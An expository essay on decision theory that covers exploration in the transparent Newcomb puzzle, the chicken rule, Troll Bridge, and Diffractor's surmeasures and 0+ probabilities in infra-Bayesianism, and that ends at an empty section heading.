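Ordinary exploration, in which an agent occasionally tries a different action, doesn't help by itself in the full-box form of the transparent puzzle. Suppose Omega wrongly forecasts 2/2 for an agent with policy 1/2, and considers only what the agent intends to do. The large box is then empty in every round, so the agent never gets to try any action when the box is full. If it explores 1% of the time, then over 1,000 rounds it leaves the small box behind about ten times. It loses about $10,000 this way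 and learns only that taking the empty box alone yields nothing.

An Omega that allows for exploration will sometimes fill the box. But the theorem of Bell and colleagues still applies, so a learner that scores single actions can settle only on 2/2.

### Intentions and a coin

Diffractor's construction from 2020 separates what the agent intends from what it does. A round goes as follows:

1. Omega forecasts the agent's intended policy, which is deterministic.
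2. Someone tosses a biased coin, which says "explore" with a small probability ε and "act as normal" otherwise. Omega knows the result.
3. If the coin says "act as normal", Omega fills the large box when the forecast begins with 1, as usual. If it says "explore", Omega does the reverse, because it knows that the agent will do the opposite of what it intends.
4. The agent looks at the large box and forms an intention. It carries the intention out on a normal round and does the opposite on an exploring one.
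5. If the intention differs from the one Omega forecast for that sight, the round counts as a contradiction (Nirvana, or ⊥ in the later theory).

Suppose again that Omega forecasts 2/2 for an agent whose intended policy is 1/2.

| Coin | What Omega expects if the box is full | Large box | What the agent does | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| act as normal | agent takes both | empty | intends to take both, takes both | not refuted |
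| explore | agent intends to take both, takes one | full | intends to take one, takes both | refuted |

In the second row, the agent reaches for both boxes although it meant to take one, and Omega had forecast that it would mean to take both. In the original puzzle, this forecast could go forever without being proved wrong. Now it has a chance ε of being proved wrong in each round.

If a forecast begins with 2, the box is empty on a normal round, which tests the second number, and full on an exploring round, which tests the first. If it begins with 1, a normal round tests the first number and an exploring round tests the second. Each number is therefore tested with probability at least ε, so all twelve false forecasts can fail, including the harmless confusion of 1/1 with 1/2.

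If a contradiction is worth infinite reward, sometimes acting at random solves the problem in a single round, because Murphy will avoid any forecast that has any chance of being contradicted. If a contradiction is worth only as much as the best ordinary result, the agent needs many rounds, as it does in the noisy puzzle that *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* discusses.

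### What the coin costs

A noisy Omega costs a one-boxer nothing as long as its forecasts of the agent's policy are accurate. The coin does cost the agent something, because it has to act on the reversed intention. With ε at 1% and accurate forecasts, the four intended policies earn:

| Intended policy | Normal round | Exploring round | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1 | box full, takes one, $1,000,000 | box empty, takes both, $1,000 | $990,010 |
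| 1/2 | box full, takes one, $1,000,000 | box empty, takes one, $0 | $990,000 |
| 2/1 | box empty, takes one, $0 | box full, takes one, $1,000,000 | $10,000 |
| 2/2 | box empty, takes both, $1,000 | box full, takes one, $1,000,000 | $10,990 |

Policies 1/1 and 1/2 no longer tie. The agent now sometimes sees an empty box, and on those rounds it does better if it intended the worse action, because the coin reverses its choice.

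With a smaller ε, the agent loses less money to the coin, but Murphy can make more false forecasts. The next table shows results for an agent that always intends 1/2 for 10,000 rounds. In the last column, Murphy chooses the most damaging number of false forecasts, and a contradicted history counts as if it had paid $1,000,000 in every round.

| Chance of exploring | Average with accurate forecasts | Worst-case average |
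|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $999,000 | $963,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $999,900 | $633,000 |
| never | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

In the first two rows, Murphy gains nothing by making a false prediction, so the agent's only loss comes from following the coin. An agent that expects to play for longer can explore less often.

### What the construction assumes

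Omega has to know how the coin landed before it fills the box, and act on that knowledge. If it ignored the coin, a forecast of 2/2 would leave the box empty in every round. The agent also couldn't prove the forecast wrong if Omega left the box empty whenever the coin landed on "explore". The fix therefore depends on what Omega knows and does, which the agent can't change by exploring more.

The agent must not know how the coin landed when it forms its intention. If it knew it was about to do the opposite of what it intended, it could intend the opposite of what it wanted, and the coin would no longer affect what it did.

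Diffractor also assumes that the agent has an internal sense of what it meant to do. In this puzzle, an outsider who knows how the coin landed could work out the intention from the action, because there are only two actions and the coin reverses them. If exploring instead meant choosing a box at random, the action would reveal nothing about the intention. Only the agent could then tell that the forecast was wrong, and if it was mistaken about its own intentions, it might see contradictions where there were none.

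### Acting against a proof

Other theories also have agents act against their own expectations, for a closely related reason. In proof-based decision theory, an agent knows its own program and its surroundings exactly and chooses by proving theorems about them. For each action, it looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take this action, my payoff is u", then takes the action with the highest proven payoff. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, credits the precise model to Vladimir Slepnev.

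Such an agent can fail at a very easy problem, known as five-and-ten. It may take $5 or $10, and it should take the $10. But it might reason as follows:

1. Taking the $5 pays 5, which is easy to prove.
2. Suppose there is a proof that the agent takes the $5. Then there is also a proof that it doesn't take the $10.
3. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. So there is also a proof that if the agent takes the $10, its payoff is 0.
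4. If the agent finds that proof before it finds the correct one, it compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5.
5. So if there is a proof that the agent takes the $5, it does take the $5.

Löb's theorem says that if a formal system of this sort can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Here P is "the agent takes the $5", so the agent can prove that it takes the $5, and it then takes the $5. Because it takes the $5, it never sees evidence against its belief that the $10 is worthless, much as no evidence ever contradicts Omega's forecast of what a 2/2 agent would do with a full box.

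Step 4 requires the agent to know something about the order in which it will find proofs. Vladimir Nesov's repair works whatever the order. Before the agent evaluates anything, it checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action, and if it can, it takes that action immediately. As long as the agent's logic proves only true statements, no such proof can exist, because the agent would take the action and make the proven statement false. This blocks the argument at step 2. Researchers call this rule "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule.

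Benson-Tilsen showed that nothing else works for a simple class of these agents. An agent in this class knows the order in which it checks the possible payoffs for each action. The only order that guarantees the best result in every problem starts by checking, for every action, whether it leads to the highest conceivable payoff. If the agent could prove that it won't take an action, it could also prove that the action would yield this maximum, so it would take the action. Infra-Bayesianism likewise treats a contradicted forecast as the best possible result.

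Benson-Tilsen still finds the rule unsatisfactory because the agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether an agent that could edit its own program would keep the rule. A commenter on *A simple approach to 5-and-10* reports that researchers later found they didn't need the rule. They also rebuilt the theory in provability logic, which a computer can decide. The earlier version needed an oracle to determine which statements were provable.

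A commenter on Diffractor's *Musings on Exploration* points out a further connection with transparent boxes. What the agent would do if it found a proof about its own action affects how well it can reason when it finds none. The agent benefits from a plan it never has to carry out, like an agent with policy 2/1 in the empty-box form, which gets the million because it would leave the thousand if it saw that the other box was empty.

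### Acting against a low probability

A logical inductor is an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a market in which traders bet on the statements and the prices serve as probabilities. In logical inductor decision theory, the agent uses these prices to estimate its payoff conditional on each action, including actions it might not take.

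The five-and-ten problem also arises here. Suppose the payoff is 0.5 for taking the $5 and 1 for taking the $10, and one trader starts with most of the money. The trader correctly bets that the payoff will be 0.5 if the agent takes the $5, but wrongly bets that it will be close to 0 if the agent takes the $10. The agent believes the prices and takes the $5. This cancels all bets about the $10, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round. In the worst case, the agent takes the $5 forever.

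The standard fix is to have the agent take any action it gives a probability below ε. The bets about the $10 then sometimes count, the trader loses money on them, and the agent ends up taking the $10 in all but a fraction ε of rounds. Every action keeps some probability, so the conditional estimates stay defined and the agent has some experience to base them on.

*Troll Bridge* (Demski, 2019) arranges such rules in a sequence, from the logical to the statistical. The agent takes an action if

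- it can prove that it won't take it;
- it gives the action probability zero;
- it gives the action a probability below ε;
- a random draw with probability ε tells it to.

Benson-Tilsen notes that, under one way of assigning probabilities to logical theories, the second rule may only raise the action's probability from zero to an infinitesimal.

The third rule also addresses a more ordinary problem that arises well before an action's probability reaches zero. *Musings on Exploration* points out that conditional estimates are already unreliable for actions the agent rarely takes. To estimate a payoff conditional on an event, the agent divides by the event's probability, and a small divisor magnifies any error. An error of 0.001 in the numerator becomes 0.01 if the event has probability 0.1, but 1 if the event has probability 0.001.

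### When only accidents supply the evidence

Exploration gives the agent experience of an action, but that experience may come from unusual circumstances. In the earlier cosmic ray problem, going left is worth 0.4 and going right is worth 0.5. But the agent goes right only when a cosmic ray makes it do so, which happens with probability 0.001, and the ray also ruins the outcome.

Suppose the agent also goes right deliberately, as an experiment, with probability ε. The estimated value of going right is then

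0.5 × ε / (ε + 0.001)

which is above 0.4 only if ε is above 0.004. So the experiments have to be more than four times as common as the cosmic rays. At ε = 0.001, going right looks to be worth 0.25, and the agent keeps going left.

Diffractor's 2021 answer requires no experiments. The agent considers two distributions, one in which it nearly always goes left and another in which it nearly always goes right. It gives an action credit for going against its expectations, which is a version of the chicken rule that applies over a much wider range of probabilities.

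The result depends on which distributions the agent considers. Suppose it considers one in which it certainly goes left unharmed, and another in which it certainly goes right because a ray has struck. Murphy then picks the first for going left, which is worth 0.4, and the second for going right, which is worth 0. The agent correctly goes left, because in the world these distributions describe, choosing to go right brings on the ray. The method only prevents the agent from treating its own habits as evidence about what it would get by breaking them; it doesn't determine which description is true.

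Diffractor defends an agent's uncertainty about its own action by comparing the agent to an adversary. The agent can read its predictions of its own action and then act against them, so it could make any definite probability wrong. A set of distributions that leaves the action open avoids this problem.

### Predictors that distinguish accidents from choices

Others can also respond differently to an exploratory action than to a deliberate one. In a variant of five-and-ten, the agent keeps what it takes and also receives a much larger bonus if a predictor was confident that the agent would take the $5. The predictor has the same beliefs as the agent, so it can't tell when the agent will explore.

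An agent that usually takes the $5 collects the bonus. When it explores by taking the $10, the predictor is just as confident as before, so the agent gets the bonus and an extra $5. It learns that taking the $10 is better, starts doing so regularly, and loses the bonus. When it later explores by taking the $5, the predictor doesn't expect this either, so the agent loses $5. The agent accurately learns the effect of taking an action unexpectedly, but it needs to know the effect of taking that action regularly.

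The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the agent plays against an opponent of similar ability that tries to copy it. The agent's random defections don't coincide with the opponent's, so they earn it more than cooperating would, and the agent learns to defect. The opponent then learns to expect this and defects as well.

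A predictor that can foresee the experiments removes this particular error, because it gives the bonus when the agent is about to take the $5 and withholds it when the agent is about to take the $10. This is why Diffractor's Omega has to know the result of the coin toss. The repair is narrow, because an agent might reasonably expect a perfect predictor to foresee a coin toss but has less reason to expect that of a driver in the desert who reads faces. If she judges only whether a hitchhiker means to pay, and he would refuse only on an unforeseeable impulse in town, she will still leave him in the desert when she wrongly judges that he doesn't mean to pay.

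### Troll Bridge

In the Troll Bridge problem, the agent is punished for exploring. It gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely, 0 for staying where it is, and −10 if the troll under the bridge blows up the bridge. The troll does this if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". *Troll Bridge* credits the results to Sam Eisenstat.

Consider an agent that gives probability 1 to everything it can prove. It crosses if it gives crossing probability zero, and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected value. The troll counts the first of these as the dumb reason. The agent can then reason as follows:

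1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, and suppose that the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent believes the proof, so it didn't cross because crossing looked better than staying.
3. It must have crossed because it gave crossing probability zero.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

So if there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove outright that crossing leads to −10, so it stays where it is. It would stay even if the explosion's payoff were only −0.000001, because it is certain that the bridge would blow up.

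Random exploration doesn't remove the problem, because the troll can also count exploring as a dumb reason to cross. The agent then reasons that if crossing were provably bad, it would cross only to explore, and the same conclusion follows. A logical inductor agent may cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 each time, and then stop permanently once it discovers this argument.

*Troll Bridge* describes the result as a catch-22. Agents without some version of the chicken rule are misled by the false proofs of five-and-ten, but agents with it are misled by this one. A commenter defends the agent, arguing that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is safe and therefore that its own logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent system can prove. A reply in the same discussion compares the case to chess. A player considering an unusual move has to work out its consequences without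 first assuming that only a madman would play it. Otherwise she might avoid a good move merely because she always avoids it.

*Musings on Exploration* argues that Troll Bridge is an unfair test. A troll could target almost any method of learning by experiment, whether the agent randomises, overestimates untried actions, or adds a bonus for the information an action might bring. It could also blow up the bridge whenever a human crossed to see what would happen. Randomised trials are among the best ways to find out what causes what, so an environment that punishes them will defeat otherwise good learners.

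This reply works better for agents that learn only from rewards. *Troll Bridge* agrees that there is nothing wrong with such an agent if it avoids a bridge that has blown up every time it tried to cross, and adds that an agent with a high enough initial estimate of the value of crossing would cross without trouble from the start. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (Demski, 2021) considers a harsher troll that also punishes anyone who crosses without a record of successful crossings. No agent can build such a record, so every agent fails, and it no longer seems that the agent could simply have crossed. In the original version it does seem that way, because only the agent's own proof keeps it off the bridge.

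Looser reasoning may avoid the problem. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* notes that an agent whose logic is somewhat imprecise may happen to block the proof. A comment on *Musings on Exploration* reports that Löb's theorem fails if one replaces "provable" with "at least 95% probable".

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

*Musings on Exploration* raises a different objection to forced exploration: some actions are irreversible. Examples include launching a nuclear arsenal and flying downwards when already near the ground. An agent that steps off a cliff in 1% of the rounds it spends near one has a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000 such rounds. Diffractor expects that a capable agent would edit forced exploration out of its own program, and would prefer an agent that explores only when the information seems worth the risk and defers to a human early on if an action might be a trap.

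Commenters reply that an agent that understood why it needed to explore might well keep the rule. They add that in logical inductor decision theory, simpler versions of an agent do most of the exploring it learns from, and the agent can simulate their decisions. Each agent then runs little risk, although exploring will still harm some of them.

Exploring only to gain information wouldn't help the agent with the empty box, because neither of its actions provides information about what Omega would find if the box were full. Diffractor's coin does provide that information, but the agent has to reverse real actions to get it. In the transparent puzzle, a reversal costs at most $1,000,000 in an exploring round, and an agent that plays often enough can make those rounds rare. An agent that also makes decisions near cliffs would need to use the coin only for the boxes, and to know beforehand which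 decisions were safe to reverse.

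## Giving unrealised outcomes an infinitesimal probability

A noisy Omega is no longer a perfect predictor, and an agent that follows a coin flip sometimes loses a million dollars. Diffractor's 2020 work, much of which developed Kosoy's ideas, contains another repair that avoids both problems. Omega never errs, and the agent always does what it intends. The only change is that the theory can mark a contradiction as possible even when its probability is zero.

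### Where the limit goes wrong

Suppose first that Omega errs with probability ε in either direction, filling the large box when it should leave it empty or leaving it empty when it should fill it. A contradiction again leads to Nirvana and its infinite reward. If Omega forecasts 2/2 for an agent with policy 1/2, the agent reaches Nirvana with probability ε, so its expected reward is as follows.

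| Chance that Omega slips | Expected reward under the false forecast |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | infinite |
| 1 in a million | infinite |
| 1 in a trillion | infinite |
| never | $1,000 |

Murphy avoids this forecast at every positive ε and chooses it at zero.

Suppose the agent knows only that ε is above zero and at most 1%. The theory works with closed sets, which contain their limits, so the case ε = 0 must be included somewhere. The agent's choice depends on where it is included.

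As ε shrinks, the environments with forecast 2/2 approach one in which the large box is always empty. One option is to add this limiting environment to the set. Murphy can then pick it, and a 1/2 agent can't contradict the forecast there.

The other option is to first find, for each policy, the distributions over outcomes that Murphy can impose with no chance of Nirvana, and then add only the limits of those distributions. When errors go both ways, a 1/2 agent has some chance of contradicting any false forecast, so only the correct forecast remains. That forecast gives a full box with probability 1 − ε, which becomes certainty in the limit. The always-empty case is excluded because every distribution approaching it includes a chance of Nirvana.

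| Policy | Worst case if the limits join the environments | Worst case if the limits join each policy's outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1 | $0 | $990,000 |
| 1/2 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| 2/1 | $0 | $0 |
| 2/2 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The amounts just above $990,000 reflect the largest error rate the agent considers, 1%. In the middle column, 1/2 and 2/2 are tied, as before. In the right-hand column, leaving the $1,000 behind is better.

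But the sets behind the right-hand column fail Diffractor's 2020 condition because they allow "empty, takes both" for policy 2/2 but not for policy 1/2, so they no longer describe an agent in one of several ordinary environments. To recover such environments, Diffractor needed a rule that Murphy may use the limit of a sequence of distributions only if those distributions gave the agent no chance of Nirvana.

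### Possible, with measure zero

Diffractor built this rule into a new object called a surmeasure. It has two parts:

- an ordinary measure, which gives each set of histories a weight of zero or more;
- a label, "possible" or "impossible", on every history that ends in Nirvana.

A Nirvana history with positive weight must be labelled "possible". One with zero weight may or may not be labelled "possible", and if it is, Diffractor writes its weight as 0+.

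A survironment is the matching kind of environment. It may give a 0+ chance to an observation that it would otherwise rule out, and that observation leads on to Nirvana. When Omega has forecast 2/2, the observation is the full box, and a 1/2 agent reaches Nirvana by taking only that box. The agent's prospects under the false forecast are then

- "empty, takes both": probability 1
- "full, takes one, Nirvana": probability 0+

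and the theory counts this as infinitely good. In ordinary measure theory, zero times infinity is zero by convention. The 0+ label reverses that convention for the histories that carry it.

The infinitesimals that game theorists use carry more information than a 0+, since they can make one unlikely event three times as likely as another. A 0+ has no size and indicates only that Murphy can't rule the history out.

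### A distance that separates zero from almost zero

The rule about limits also needs a notion of distance under which an arbitrarily small chance of Nirvana stays well away from no chance at all. Diffractor's surmetric does this by taking the larger of two numbers:

distance = max( d(m₁, m₂) + |b₁ − b₂| , γᵗ )

The term d is a standard distance between measures. It depends on how much weight has to move, and how far, to turn one measure into the other. Histories that differ only late on count as close together. The b terms record the reward that the agent expects in cases it has already ruled out, and they are zero in what follows. The new term is γᵗ, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1, and t is the length of the shortest Nirvana history that is possible under one measure and impossible under the other. If there is no such history, this term is zero.

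Take γ = 0.9 and the 1/2 agent under forecast 2/2. The history "full, takes one, Nirvana" contains two observations, so if each counts as one step, γᵗ is 0.81. Error rates of 1% and 0.1% both make the history possible, so only the ordinary distance between them counts, and that is at most 0.009. An error rate of zero makes the history impossible, so it is 0.81 away from an error rate of 0.1%, and also 0.81 away from one in a trillion.

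The noisy measures therefore get closer and closer together without ever approaching the noiseless one. Similarly, the fractions 1.4, 1.41, 1.414 and so on get closer and closer to √2, but √2 isn't a fraction, so the sequence has no limit among the fractions. Mathematicians "complete" a set by adding the missing limits of such sequences. Diffractor proved that completing the ordinary measures under the surmetric gives exactly the surmeasures.

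The first half of the proof takes a sequence of measures that get arbitrarily close to one another. Two measures that disagree about a Nirvana history of length t are at least γᵗ apart, so the measures must eventually agree about every short Nirvana history, and later about longer and longer ones. Each history's label therefore eventually stops changing. The second half shows that ordinary measures can approach any surmeasure, by giving each 0+ history a small positive weight and shrinking the total of these weights towards zero.

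The surmetric prevents a chance of Nirvana from disappearing in the limit as it gets smaller, but not as it moves further into the future. In a series of cases where the agent can refute the forecast only in round 10, then only in round 100, then only in round 1,000, and so on, γᵗ shrinks as t grows, so the series approaches a measure without any Nirvana. The theory separately requires that changes to the agent's policy in the far future have little effect on what happens now. Omega may fill today's box according to what it forecasts for the next 100 rounds, but not according to whether the agent will take one box in every round forever. Diffractor needs this condition to prove that a best policy exists.

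### From policies to survironments and back

An acausal hypothesis assigns a set of distributions to each policy and makes no use of Nirvana. A surcausal hypothesis is one that comes from a set of survironments. Diffractor's translation from acausal to surcausal uses policies that are only partly specified. For the full-box form it works like this:

1. Take the partial policy "take both boxes if the large one is empty", which leaves the response to a full box undecided. One outcome the hypothesis allows for it is "empty, takes both", since this is what happens to a 2/2 agent.
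2. Complete the policy to 1/2, so that the agent takes only the large box if it is full.
3. Keep "empty, takes both" as an outcome for the completed policy, but give a 0+ chance to the Nirvana history that the new instruction opens up, "full, takes one, Nirvana".

The bad outcome is now in the set for 1/2, as it would be with ordinary environments, but the 0+ keeps Murphy from using it. Translating back means deleting every entry with any chance of Nirvana, including a chance of 0+.

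Diffractor proved that translating an acausal hypothesis in this way and then back returns the original. Diffractor also proved that two hypotheses give every policy the same worst case, whatever the agent's rewards, if and only if they are identical once the entries with Nirvana are deleted. The survironments therefore never change what the agent chooses. They are for theorists who want to picture the agent as living in some unknown environment that responds to its actions. Diffractor says that anyone who finds survironments unappealing can work with the acausal hypothesis directly.

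The choice itself is the updateless one, with a worst case added. Let S be a set of policy-dependent environments, and suppose that there is a common limit on how much late changes of policy can matter in them. Diffractor's theorem is that the hypothesis built from S selects the policies

argmax over π of ( inf over e in S of E[U | π, e] )

If S contains a single environment, this is the ordinary updateless choice. The environments needn't contain accurate predictors, or any predictors at all.

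Suppose an agent knows it faces one of the two forms of the transparent puzzle, with a perfect Omega, but has no idea how likely each form is.

| Policy | Full-box form | Empty-box form | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 1/2 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 2/1 | $0 | $1,001,000 | $0 |
| 2/2 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent chooses 1/1 and is sure to get $1,000,000. If it knew it faced the empty-box form, it would choose 2/1 and get $1,000 more.

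### The transparent puzzle with 0+

In the full-box form with a perfect Omega, Murphy now has these options.

| Policy | Forecast 1/1 | Forecast 1/2 | Forecast 2/1 | Forecast 2/2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1 | $1,000,000 | 0+ chance of Nirvana | 0+ chance of Nirvana | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| 1/2 | 0+ chance of Nirvana | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | 0+ chance of Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
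| 2/1 | Nirvana | Nirvana | $0 | Nirvana | $0 |
| 2/2 | Nirvana | Nirvana | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The four cells marked 0+ are the wrong forecasts that the agent's behaviour never contradicts. Two are harmful and two are harmless. Murphy avoids all four, so each policy earns what a perfect Omega would pay it. The agent gets the right answer in a single round, at no monetary cost.

### What the agent thinks when it sees the million

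The agent also sticks to its plan after it makes an observation. Diffractor's update rule holds the agent's plans for all other observations fixed and calculates the agent's worst-case value in two cases, one where the observation always leads to a reward of 1 and one where it always leads to a reward of 0. The rule then divides by the difference between these two values instead of by the observation's probability.

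Count $1,000,000 as 1 and $1,000 as 0.001, and suppose the agent plans to take both boxes if the large one is empty. Its remaining options are 1/2 and 2/2. When it sees a full box, the calculation is:

- If a full box led to a reward of 1, policy 1/2 would get 1 and policy 2/2 would get 0.001, so the best is 1.
- If a full box led to 0, policy 1/2 would get 0 and policy 2/2 would get 0.001, so the lowest is 0.

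The gap is 1, so the update doesn't divide zero by zero, even though a 2/2 agent could never have seen this full box. The agent then values taking only the large box at 1 and taking both at 0.001. Although it can see $1,001,000, it values taking both at $1,000 because policy 2/2 puts all the probability on the empty box. Diffractor proved in general that an agent using this rule never comes to disagree with its original ranking of policies.

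The result can be worse when the agent sees an empty box. Suppose the agent plans to take only the large box if it is full. Its remaining options, 1/1 and 1/2, both lead to a full box for certain, so what follows an empty box doesn't affect either option's value. The gap between their values is 1 − 1 = 0, and the agent has to drop the hypothesis. As with Bayes' rule, a single wrong prediction by an otherwise excellent Omega is enough to rule the hypothesis out.

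The rule also requires the agent to know everything it would do after observations it hasn't made. Diffractor describes this as a theoretical ideal that real agents don't meet.

### Why the reward has to be infinite

Suppose Nirvana were worth N dollars instead. Under forecast 2/2, a 1/2 agent would get $1,000 from the empty box plus 0+ times N. For any finite N the second part adds nothing, so no finite N would make Murphy prefer the correct forecast. With real noise, a finite N can be enough in one round, but it must be about $100 million if Omega errs one time in a hundred, and about $1 trillion if it errs one time in a million.

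The version of the theory that deletes probability cannot represent 0+ either. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* explains its sets of contributions as fuzzy sets, to which a distribution can belong partially. The degree of membership is the largest fraction of the distribution that the set contains. In the noisy puzzle, a 1/2 agent under forecast 2/2 contradicts the forecast with probability ε, so the distribution "empty, takes both" has membership 1 − ε. The membership is 0.99 for an error rate of 1%, 0.999999 for one in a million, and 1 for a perfect Omega. An error rate of 0+ would need a membership below 1 but above every other number below 1, and no such real number exists.

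Infinite rewards make the rest of the theory harder to use. When the agent updates, it must first discard any distribution in which Nirvana might have occurred in the cases it didn't see, or its record of what it expected in those cases would become infinite. Building a prior is also awkward, because mixing hypotheses that contain Nirvana can break the conditions they have to satisfy. One has to remove Nirvana, mix the hypotheses and then put it back. Diffractor expected most of these complications to disappear if Nirvana were worth an ordinary reward of 1 in every round, but that reward is finite, so 0+ would have no effect.

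### No evidence from an event that never happens

Unlike real noise, a 0+ chance never produces a full box for an agent that Omega expects to take both. A 0+ chance therefore doesn't help the 2/2 agent from earlier that couldn't tell a responsive Omega from a box that is always empty. Even if the Omega hypothesis includes a 0+ chance of a full box, a run of empty boxes still has probability 1 under both hypotheses. The agent that feared Omega's rival also still has no reason to switch.

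What 0+ can do is break the tie between 1/2 and 2/2. Suppose an agent gives 99.9% to the encoding without 0+, which guarantees $1,000 under either policy, and 0.1% to the encoding with it. Policy 2/2 is still worth $1,000, while policy 1/2 is worth

0.001 × $1,000,000 + 0.999 × $1,000 = $1,999

so the agent chooses 1/2, and an accurate Omega shows it the million in the first round. A very small share of the prior is enough, as long as no other hypothesis pulls harder the other way. But that share has to come from whoever wrote the prior. As long as the agent follows 2/2, both encodings predict an empty box every time, and its experience can't favour one of them.

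Diffractor acknowledged that the 2020 analysis doesn't cover learning, and that limitation applies here too. In the discussion of the work, Diffractor added that determining which hypotheses are well-behaved enough for an agent to learn to act optimally under them was still a large open problem.

A year later, Diffractor called the 2020 essay "somewhat embarrassing" and blamed its many conditions and hacks on having written it before the mathematics had become elegant. Diffractor was criticising the machinery and did not retract the theorems. The later work handles acausal problems with the graded condition, x-pseudocausality, instead of an infinite reward. The introduction to the 2020 series now says that the series' notation is obsolete and refers newcomers to Gelb's series, which uses neither infinite rewards nor 0+ for these puzzles.

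## Whether an agent should be expected to win such puzzles

The repairs so far change the predictor, the agent or the mathematics so that the agent gets the million. Another response is to keep the agent as it is and treat the puzzle as unfair. Perhaps no reasonable learner could satisfy a predictor that pays people for what they would do in a situation they never meet. When Kosoy raised this possibility on AXRP in 2021, she said pseudocausality might be a good enough standard of fairness, but she wasn't sure. She later leaned towards accepting it.

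### Puzzles that no agent should be blamed for losing

For any way of making decisions, someone can invent a puzzle that punishes it. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) describes a superintelligence that offers a parent two boxes, A with $1,000 and B with $2,000, and that will kill her daughter unless she picks by alphabetical order. The superintelligence reads her thoughts, so taking box A to save her daughter doesn't count. In a milder version, box A contains a million dollars if and only if a predictor expects the agent to choose alphabetically.

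Agents that alphabetise do better in both versions, and an agent that could rewrite its own program would switch to alphabetising for this puzzle. Yudkowsky doesn't conclude that alphabetising is rational. He calls a puzzle fair only if doing badly at it reflects poorly on the agent's rationality. This puzzle is unfair because the payoff depends on how the agent reaches its choice.

Defenders of causal decision theory have made the same complaint about Newcomb's problem. Gibbard and Harper, whom Yudkowsky quotes, argue that a predictor who rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich. Yudkowsky answers that whoever takes one box gets the million regardless of their reasoning, even if they do it because "one" comes before "two" in the alphabet. In his view, the payoff in a fair puzzle may depend on what sort of choice the agent makes, but on nothing else about the agent.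 Nozick's original version fails this test because his predictor leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to decide by tossing a coin.

Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar standard and admit that they can't yet define it precisely. Their functional agent, Fiona, always loses if someone keeps a copy of her and punishes whoever does what the copy does. Other agents may avoid the punishment, even though it depends only on the action.

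Kosoy also uses the alphabetical example to argue that we need some standard of fairness. She would add pseudocausality to it, so that the environment may not punish the agent for what it would do in a situation with probability zero. The three standards sort the puzzles roughly as follows.

| What the payoffs may depend on | Original Newcomb's problem | Full-box form, Omega sometimes fills the box by mistake | Full-box form, perfect Omega | Alphabetical boxes |
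|---|---|---|---|---|
| actions the agent has already taken | unfair | unfair | unfair | unfair |
| what the agent would do in situations it has some chance of meeting | fair | fair | unfair | unfair |
| what the agent would do in any situation | fair | fair | fair | unfair |

The standard in the top row suits causal decision theory, since Yudkowsky argues that no agent can outperform a causal one on puzzles that meet it. The middle row gives Kosoy's standard, and the standard in the bottom row is usually associated with updateless and functional decision theories.

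Yudkowsky's own definition is stricter than the bottom row, because it allows a puzzle to refer only to decisions that the agent "does definitely face" at some point. A 2/2 agent never faces a decision about a full box if Omega is perfect, so a literal reading excludes the puzzle that Kosoy wants to exclude. But Yudkowsky writes that any reflectively consistent theory would leave the thousand behind when the boxes are transparent. An agent is reflectively consistent if it never wishes it had a different decision procedure.

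He discusses Gibbard and Harper's version there, in which the predictor makes mistakes. Of a million subjects, 10,000 find the million dollars, and 100 of those take the thousand as well. Because the predictor sometimes fills the box for people who take everything, the puzzle passes Kosoy's test. The transparent puzzle that Yudkowsky and Soares work through also passes, since its predictor is right only 99% of the time. The dispute therefore covers fewer cases than it might seem to.

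### Kosoy's argument from learning

Kosoy's case for the extra condition goes roughly like this:

1. A learning agent drops any hypothesis that its observations rule out.
2. In a puzzle that isn't pseudocausal, the payoff can depend on what the agent would do after an observation that, according to the puzzle's assumptions, never happens.
3. To win, the agent would have to keep acting on those assumptions after making that observation.
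4. A learner can't do this, because it would already have dropped them.
5. Losing such a puzzle is therefore no fault in a learner.

She says an agent that did carry on would be "too updateless". She considers learnability important enough that she would give up reflective consistency in these puzzles to keep it.

One critic replied that he expects learning agents to solve such problems despite the difficulties. Kosoy answered that there is probably "a literal impossibility theorem" against this, but she has not stated one. Such a theorem couldn't cover every learner, because an agent that tries out whole policies with Exp3 can learn to leave the thousand behind if Omega forecasts the policy the agent has just picked. Diffractor proved that any hypothesis which responds to actions one at a time is pseudocausal. This result is closer to what Kosoy needs, but it limits what such hypotheses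 can express and doesn't show that a good learner must use them.

The argument is also weaker for the full-box form than it looks, because a full box doesn't contradict the hypothesis that Omega is perfect. An agent with policy 1/2 sees a full box in every round, just as the hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis rules out a full box only for an agent that plans to take both boxes. That agent could see the million without giving up the hypothesis if it changed its plan before the forecast, but its experience gives it no reason to change.

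### Reasons to expect the million anyway

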